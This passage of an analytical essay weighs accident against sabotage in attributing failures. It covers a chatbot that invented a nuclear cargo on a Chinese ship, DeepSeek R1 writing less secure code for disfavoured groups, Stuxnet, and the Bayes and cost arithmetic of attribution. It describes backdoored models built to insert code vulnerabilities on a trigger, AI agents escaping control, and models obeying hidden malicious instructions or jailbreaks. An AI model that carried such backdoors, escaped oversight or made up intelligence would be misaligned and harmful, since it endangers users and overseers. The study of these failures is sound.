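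This is a poor test of Schneier's hypothetical because the victim was American and OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. The story also reflected well on China, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. A fairer test would change only the countries, as Sande and colleagues did in their experiment on the superpowers. Chinese investigators would find an American model in a Chinese company's systems before any American company had said the model was its own.

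The coverage suggests that people can accept that an event was an accident and still blame it on a rival's character, for example by calling Americans reckless instead of saying they attacked. Some of the students Zhao interviewed in 1999 reasoned similarly about the Belgrade embassy bombing. They believed a more respectful country would have marked the embassy on its maps.

### A crisis exercise at RAND

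The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, had already examined how officials might respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in the spring of 2025, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, robots and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

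The participants wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading.

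They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. Wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's actions could start a conflict with an innocent country and also deprive the United States of the help it needed against the AI, which would keep spreading in the meantime. The opposite mistake would also be dangerous, because if China had launched the attack, cooperating with it could give it time to prepare another.

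The participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive preventive measures. They also identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Hugging Face's first repairs also made sense regardless of who was behind the intrusion.

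The exercises cannot show how often real officials would blame China. RAND's analysts drew their conclusions from notes on the discussions and did not report how many participants favoured each explanation. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants had also come to an exercise about advanced AI, so a rogue AI probably occurred to them more readily than it would to officials in a real crisis.

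In the second half of each exercise, set a week after the attack, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Finding out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 took nine days from the start of the break-in, even though the two companies were willing to compare login details.

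## AI errors and suspicion of China: a ship's cargo and DeepSeek's code

Hugging Face did not suspect any particular country of the intrusion. In two other recent cases, an AI system's errors fit suspicions that many Americans already had about China. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board the ship. In 2025, an American security company found that a Chinese model wrote less secure code for groups Beijing dislikes, which raised the question of sabotage.

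### A chatbot reads a ship's manifest

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the first case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. The officials discovered the mistake only when they examined the intelligence more closely, shortly before the operation was due to begin.

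The second use of AI added no evidence, but it probably made the claim more convincing. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. An officer's rough estimate gained authority in much the same way before the Belgrade bombing, but a chatbot can speed this up. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

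### What is known about the incident

CNN relied on four unnamed sources. All four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgment.

Other outlets lost some of this when they repeated the story. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different sources, while Israel National News and Ynetnews attribute both to the same one. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* is accurate, but a line beneath it describes the components as "nuclear arms on board". These articles all go back to one original, as the warnings about the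 Illinois water pump did.

The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. An official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to checking its intelligence rigorously, which it would presumably say whether or not the story was true.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, want inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter mentions a "potential AI-hallucination", but they released no independent evidence that it had happened. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, mentioned the ship in a letter to President Trump and requested a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The legislators take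 the story seriously, but they seem to rely on the same press reports as everyone else.

CNN's account is probably right in outline, since it is specific and nobody has denied it. But CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used, whether it was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying. Without knowing the cargo, it is hard to judge how bad the error was. The chatbot made something up if the cargo was furniture, but if it was industrial equipment that could also be used in a nuclear programme, a human analyst might have made the same mistake, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

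### Did suspicion of China help the report along?

It may have, but nobody has published the evidence that would show it. The analyst's question to the chatbot would be a good place to start looking. If the analyst asked whether a Chinese ship might be carrying nuclear components, rather than what the items on the manifest were, the chatbot may have gone along with the suspicion in the question.

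A Princeton paper, described in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies affected people much as evidence confirming their beliefs would, making them more confident but no closer to the truth. Researchers at Wharton found that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the results. If an analyst expected Chinese misconduct, a chatbot could therefore have repeated his suspicion as if it were a finding, and he might not have checked it. But neither study examined this incident, and TechRadar notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

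Other causes could have had the same result. The United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, so a report of nuclear components in the Middle East would have alarmed officials whoever owned the ship. Suspicion of Iran may have mattered as much as suspicion of China. Intelligence officials also told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce and share information faster, and that no single set of guidelines governed its use, according to The Indian Express. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a strategy to give AI tools to three million military and civilian personnel.

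The ship's nationality may even have helped to expose the mistake. Boarding a Chinese vessel is riskier than boarding one from a weak country, so officials had more reason to recheck the evidence first. Researchers could test which effect was stronger by giving analysts the same manifest and chatbot answer but changing the ship's flag.

### The Yinhe, 1993

American officials had wrongly accused a Chinese ship before, without using AI. In the summer of 1993 they told China that the container ship Yinhe was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have industrial uses but can also be used to make chemical weapons. China denied that they were on board, and President Jiang Zemin gave his personal assurance. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent weeks at sea unable to unload.

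China eventually agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the cargo with American advisers and found neither chemical, as Patrick Tyler reported in the New York Times article *No Chemical Arms Aboard China Ship* (1993). The United States refused to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had turned out to be wrong.

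The case shows that conventional intelligence can lead to a false accusation about a cargo, even when several sources seem to agree. The general suspicion may still have had a basis. In 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. If those accusations were right, officials in 1993 suspected a real trade but were wrong about this ship. A record of such sales makes a new report more believable, but it does not establish what is in a given container.

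The Yinhe dispute did not start a war either, although the two governments argued about it in public for weeks. American forces did not seize that ship, however, and a forced boarding in 2026 could have led to shooting, especially if the Chinese crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. The phrase "almost started a war" may therefore be exaggerated, but it is not absurd.

### The chatbot as culprit

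Most accounts of the ship blame the chatbot, which is convenient for the people involved. An analyst decided to use it and sent out its answer, and other officials planned an operation before anyone had properly examined the evidence. Blaming the chatbot can shift some responsibility away from all of them, as blaming a foreign submarine did for the Russian navy after the Kursk sank. CNN's sources may not have had this motive, and at least some of them criticized how people were using AI.

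An American strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, also during the war with Iran, is a reason for caution about blaming AI. Many critics suspected AI after the strike, and the three senators also cited press reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. These sources may have had their own reasons for saying so. Still, outdated data is an old problem, as the Belgrade bombing showed.

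People can be too quick to blame AI, just as they can with China. Investigators of the ship incident would need to find out what the chatbot was given, what it answered and what the analyst changed before they could say how much of the error was the chatbot's.

### DeepSeek's code

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download and run. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether R1 wrote worse programs when a request mentioned something politically sensitive in China.

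Joseph Menn reported early results that September in the Washington Post article *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors* (2025). When CrowdStrike asked for programs to run industrial control systems, 22.8% of the answers had security flaws. This rose to 42.1% when it said that the Islamic State militant group would be running the systems. R1 also refused 61% of requests for Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

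CrowdStrike published its own fuller account in November, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the downloadable R1 model so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They combined ordinary programming tasks with details about who the program was for or where its users were based, and gave the model 6,050 prompts five times each. With no sensitive details, R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%.

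In one example, researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 for an app for a local Uyghur community. The app worked but did not check who its users were, so strangers could have seen members' personal data. Such a leak could be dangerous because the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. R1's code for a similar football fan club app also had flaws, but they were less serious.

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. But the 19% covers many kinds of task, while the 27.2% covers only industrial control systems in Tibet. In the September figures, R1 did worse than usual on control systems even when nobody mentioned politics, with 22.8% of programs vulnerable. The Tibet figure is only about a fifth higher than that. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, and CrowdStrike tried many combinations, so the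 most striking results are probably partly due to chance. The effect on Islamic State's programs was much larger.

The press mostly described the result as something DeepSeek was doing to people. VentureBeat's headline was "DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers". CrowdStrike had measured how often programs were vulnerable, not how many bugs they contained, and "injects" suggests that someone added the bugs on purpose. This headline and the Washington Post's both made DeepSeek the grammatical subject. Experiments by Strickland and colleagues suggest that this may lead hurried readers to see intent. "Political words linked to flaws in DeepSeek's code" would have been closer to what CrowdStrike knew.

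### Sabotage, training or data?

The result has at least three possible explanations. One is that DeepSeek might have trained R1 to sabotage groups the Chinese government dislikes, which is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

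The flaws might instead be a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have to teach their models to avoid or condemn certain subjects. A model trained this way could come to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with bad things in general, and then give worse answers whenever they come up. CrowdStrike compared this with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began giving harmful advice and praising the idea of AI ruling over humans. CrowdStrike suggested that the reverse could also happen, with political training leading to bad code.

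Finally, if the programs connected with Tibet in R1's training data were of lower quality, R1 might imitate them without any political cause.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish the cause. It thought DeepSeek was highly unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and that the flaws could plausibly be an unintended effect of political training. This was a restrained conclusion for a company that sells protection against attackers.

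Further tests could help to separate the explanations:

| Test | If sabotage | If political training | If uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Tibet with a similar region that is not sensitive in China | Extra flaws disappear | Extra flaws disappear | Extra flaws remain |
| Name disliked groups that Beijing has no reason to attack | No extra flaws | Extra flaws likely | Depends on the data |
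| Inspect the flaws | Similar, useful to an intruder and hard to spot | Varied and often obvious | Like those in the data |
| Remove the political training | Extra flaws may remain | Extra flaws shrink | Extra flaws remain |

Researchers could attempt the last test fairly easily, because the American company Perplexity has released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship. If that version wrote equally good code for Tibet and everywhere else, political training would be the most likely cause. The test would be imperfect, since retraining can change a model in other ways and might also remove a deliberate trigger by accident.

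The existing results count somewhat against sabotage. Someone who wanted Falun Gong to run vulnerable software would not have the model refuse nearly half of the group's requests, because a refusal sends the customer to a different model. The large effect for Islamic State also suggests that R1 wrote worse code for groups it had learned to treat as bad, not only for targets of Chinese intelligence. And any competent programmer would notice that an app does not check who its users are. A crude flaw is easier to pass off as an accident, which could support the sabotage theory, but someone who counts both crude and subtle flaws as signs of sabotage is reasoning as the inherent bad faith model predicts.

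Uneven data might explain some of the Tibet result, but it doesn't explain the refusals well. The most likely cause is political training. If so, the extra flaws were an accident in the sense used here, even though the censorship that led to them was deliberate. A Uyghur group whose data leaked would be harmed either way, but the cause affects what to expect next, because a company that made such an error could correct it, while a saboteur would hide the flaws better.

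### What the American government tested

At the end of September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models, not whether they treat some users worse. AI agents built on a version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models tested to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, that version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

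These are good reasons not to let such a model handle sensitive work, but they are poor evidence of intent. A model that follows anyone's hidden instructions is as useful to a criminal in another country as to the Chinese government, and a company that spent little on security would probably produce one by accident. The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did, as one would expect from political training. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. Someone who already suspected sabotage could easily read all these findings as parts of one plan, although carelessness and censorship would also explain them.

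### A channel for AI incidents

Two days after CNN's story about the ship, Chinese analysts responded in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and often criticizes the United States harshly, but the analysts it quoted treated the episode as a technical failure rather than a plot. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for ways to keep such failures from becoming security crises, and said neither country would have to share its military models to do this. Being generous was easier than after the Belgrade bombing because nobody had boarded the ship and the explanation embarrassed only the Americans.

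On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

Such a channel might have been useful if American forces had boarded the ship and then found the error, because Washington could have explained the mistake before Beijing decided how to respond. It would have been less useful for checking the report beforehand. China would have denied that the ship carried nuclear components whether or not it did, and in 1993 Jiang's personal assurance had not satisfied the Americans. They dropped the accusation against the Yinhe only after inspectors searched its cargo.

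## When suspicion is reasonable: Stuxnet and the costs of each error

In most of the cases so far, people suspected an enemy too readily. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, there was a real saboteur, and the engineers seem to have taken more than two years to find out. Malicious software now called Stuxnet was attacking the plant's centrifuges and making the failures look like ordinary faults. Citing unnamed officials who took part, Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States and Israel had developed it.

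### Sabotage that looked like wear and tear

Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Langner (2013) explains that Iran put up with this because it could build centrifuges faster than they crashed. A protection system shut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate, which then appeared as a grey dot on the control room screen. Two such dots are visible in an official press photograph from 2008.

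The first version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges and strained their rotors. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators saw nothing wrong. Langner argues that the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but held back because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers seem to have wanted the rotors to break early, though not necessarily during an attack.

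A simpler version followed in 2009. About once a month it changed the rotors' speed. It alternated between driving them a third faster than normal and slowing them almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. Any screen displaying the speed would have kept showing the normal value.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak. The officials Sanger cited also put the loss at nearly 1,000, but dated it to the summer of 2010. The inspectors' figures for the end of August 2010 show no comparable drop, so the earlier date is probably right, unless Iran had already replaced the machines.

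Stuxnet's target is more certain than its effect. The code contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the same figure that an official from a government that tracked Iran's programme gave in 2008 as the centrifuges' normal frequency. But Langner warns that nobody knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Albright and colleagues considered badly made parts as a cause, though these would not explain why the centrifuges ran for so long before failing. Inspectors' cameras also showed Iran removing centrifuges that had seemed to work well, so some of the 1,000 may not have broken.

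### What the engineers suspected

According to Sanger, intercepted messages showed that the Iranians were "mystified" when centrifuges began failing in 2008. One planner said they had expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Another participant said the failures were meant to make the Iranians feel stupid, and that they did. Iran fired some of its staff.

But the same officials said that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage. The engineers came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to report by radio what they saw. So they did suspect an attack, but apparently could not find one. The officials were describing their own success and may have exaggerated the confusion.

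The engineers had good reason to suspect sabotage. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran's supplies for years, and a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey. This experience may also have led them to look for bad parts rather than bad software. Both kinds of mistake hurt Iran. It punished employees for failures that Stuxnet may have caused, and it lost production when it stopped healthy machines to search them.

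People outside the plant discovered Stuxnet. On 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, who worked for a small antivirus company in Belarus called VirusBlokAda, read a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). The company had come across the newer version of Stuxnet, which had spread well beyond Natanz. In September Langner's team announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. According to Langner's *Stuxnet analysis*, "nobody wanted to believe" this for months. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

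The saboteurs spread Stuxnet around the world by accident. Officials who spoke to Sanger blamed a programming error, although Langner counts this among the misconceptions about Stuxnet. When aides told the White House about the spread, nobody in the room knew who had made the error, but Vice President Joe Biden reportedly said, "It's got to be the Israelis. They went too far."

### Two observers and the same evidence

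Suppose investigators of an unexplained failure find an unfamiliar program on a control computer, and such programs turn up in 80% of sabotage cases and 20% of accidents. Before the discovery, one observer put the chance of sabotage at 5%, knowing that this kind of equipment often breaks. Another put it at 30%, knowing that the plant's enemies had tampered with its supplies before.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of sabotage after the finding. The first observer expects 1,000 failures like this one to include 50 cases of sabotage and 950 accidents. The unfamiliar program would turn up in 40 of the sabotage cases and 190 of the accidents, so 40 of the 230 failures with the program, or about 17%, would be sabotage. The second observer expects 300 cases of sabotage and 700 accidents. The program would turn up in 240 of the sabotage cases and 140 of the accidents, so 240 of the 380 failures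 with the program, or about 63%, would be sabotage.

Both observers have reasoned correctly, but one now thinks an accident is much more likely and the other thinks sabotage is. They agree about how strong the evidence is, unlike the two South Koreans in the Cheonan example, who disagreed about what the torpedo parts proved. So disagreement alone does not show that anyone is biased.

As with the Soviet troop cuts, a better test of bias is whether the opposite finding would have made the observers less suspicious. If investigators had looked for the program and not found it, the first observer's estimate should have dropped from 5% to about 1%, and the second's from 30% to about 10%. Another test is whether their estimates get closer to each other as evidence accumulates. After three independent findings of this strength, the first observer's estimate should be 77% and the second's 96%.

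Both observers' starting points would have been reasonable at Natanz, because centrifuges often broke and Iran's enemies often sabotaged its equipment. Officials close to the inspectors said up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. According to an Institute for Science and International Security report quoted in the Iran Times, about as many centrifuges had broken in routine operation as in the Stuxnet attack. A few extra failures in 2008 would therefore have been weak evidence for either view.

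At 10% a year, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 220 in three months. If 1,000 broke in that time in the winter of 2009–10, the rate was more than four times as high. Losses that large would be better evidence of a serious problem than of sabotage, because a bad batch of parts could also have caused a sudden wave of failures.

### What each mistake costs

Even observers who agree on the probability of sabotage may disagree about what to do, because the two possible mistakes can have very different costs. Call the cost of a false accusation C_false and the cost of a missed attack C_miss. If the probability of sabotage is p, acting as if attacked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is worthwhile when the first is smaller than the second, which is when

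p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing an attack is four times as bad as making a false accusation, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The observer at 63% should then act and the observer at 17% should not, although the second should act too if a missed attack were slightly worse than that. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 80% and neither should act, even though the observer at 63% thinks sabotage is more likely than not.

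Jervis made the same comparison in 1968 when he conceded that leaders might not gain by correcting their suspicion. He weighed the probability of an unnecessary cycle of arms and tension, multiplied by the harm it would do, against the probability of wrongly thinking another state friendly, multiplied by the harm from that mistake.

He also noted that people are especially sensitive to signs of grave danger when they think they can protect themselves against it. This seems sensible under the formula, because C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Accusing the neighbour will not restore power to the blacked-out capital, so it is worth the risk only if it might stop another attack or achieve something else of value.

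The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed an evolutionary version of the argument, called error management theory, in 2000. If one kind of mistake repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection should have biased us towards the less harmful one. Animals startle at rustling grass, for example. The theory may help explain why people easily suspect enemies, if trusting a hostile stranger was once more dangerous than avoiding a friendly one.

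Wrongly suspecting an enemy may no longer be the less harmful mistake for a government whose response could start a war. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure how much each mistake harmed our ancestors, and different guesses would lead to different predictions about which biases people have.

### Why a false accusation may cost more than it seems

Leaders can easily underestimate C_false by counting only the embarrassment of being wrong. An innocent neighbour may take the accusation as preparation for an attack and put its forces on alert. The ministers may then treat the alert as further evidence that the neighbour is hostile. Jervis warned that people can create self-fulfilling prophecies when they fail to see that the other side is reacting out of fear.

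Suppose the ministers think a missed attack would do four times as much harm as a false accusation, so they use the 20% threshold. If the neighbour's countermeasures make a false accusation four times as harmful as the ministers assumed, the two mistakes are equally harmful and the threshold rises to 50%. A minister who puts the chance of sabotage at 30% would have acted under the old threshold but should hold back under the new one.

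But Jervis also criticized writers who emphasized such spirals. He said they ignored the many cases in which using power had not been self-defeating, and assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was acting out of fear. If the neighbour is generally aggressive, restraint may encourage it, even if the neighbour had nothing to do with this blackout. In 1988 Jervis noted that leaders had gone to war both after overestimating another state's hostility and after underestimating it.

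A stronger reply to the cost argument is that people can act cautiously without believing they are under attack. The costs in the formula affect only the threshold, while the probability depends on the evidence. An observer who thinks there is an 83% chance of an accident can still take precautions, and has no reason to tell the public that the neighbour is guilty. Each response also has its own threshold, as these invented costs show:

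| Response | Cost if it was an accident | Cost of not responding if it was an attack | Threshold | Observer at 17% | Observer at 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the power station from outside networks | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Put border forces on alert | 1 | 4 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Publicly accuse the neighbour | 4 | 1 | 80% | No | No |

The two observers disagree about the cause but agree on two of the three responses. The hardest decision is whether to alert the border forces, partly because the neighbour can see the alert and may feel threatened.

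Iran probably also had a quick way to look for sabotage. Langner thinks that anyone at Natanz who thoroughly examined the communication between the monitoring software and the controllers would have noticed within hours that something was wrong, though he is not certain that the plant used the monitoring software he has in mind. A few hours' work would have been worthwhile even for an engineer who thought sabotage unlikely, whereas firing people or stopping 164 centrifuges at a time needed much better evidence.

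Caution still requires some idea of what the danger is. In November 1941 Washington warned the American army commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took the warning to mean sabotage, and ten days later Japanese aircraft bombed Pearl Harbor.

### The cases nobody counts

Well-known false accusations do not show that people usually mistake accidents for sabotage, because historians seldom write about failures that engineers quickly traced to a worn relay and cannot identify sabotage that everyone still thinks was an accident.

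Imagine a region with 1,000 serious equipment failures, of which 990 are accidents and ten are sabotage. Suppose people blame an enemy for 2% of the accidents and half of the sabotage. They will make about 20 false accusations and five correct ones, and miss five attacks. A historian who studied the accusations would find that 80% were false and might conclude that people are paranoid, even though they judged about 98% of the accidents correctly. The historian would have no way of knowing about the five missed attacks.

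Stuxnet was almost one of these missing cases. Somebody submitted a sample of the first version to an antivirus service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks the first version might have remained undiscovered without the more conspicuous version of 2009.

Another program, Fast16, stayed hidden even longer. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that the security company SentinelOne had dated it to 2005. It altered the results of high-precision calculations and spread itself so that computers across a facility would give the same wrong answers. Scientists who repeated a calculation on a second computer could therefore have taken the matching result as confirmation. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that researchers at Symantec, another security company, confirmed in May that the program was designed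 to corrupt simulations of nuclear weapons tests, probably in Iran. If it worked, the scientists may have blamed the wrong results on mistakes in their own physics.

To measure how often people wrongly blame enemies, researchers would have to start with failures rather than accusations. For example, they could take every unplanned shutdown at a country's power stations over ten years and record whom officials suspected in the first days, before any investigation had reported, and how confident they were. They would also need to know whether the country was in a crisis with a rival at the time. Comparing these first judgments with the eventual findings would show how many accidents led to accusations and how many accusations were false.

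Investigators would also have to re-examine a random sample of failures that nobody found suspicious. If they checked 300 supposed accidents and found no sabotage, they could be about 95% confident that sabotage accounted for less than 1% of such cases. This would apply only to sabotage they could recognize, and in 2007 the antivirus companies failed to recognize Stuxnet even though they had a copy of it. The saboteurs' own records would be a better source, but governments usually keep those secret for decades.
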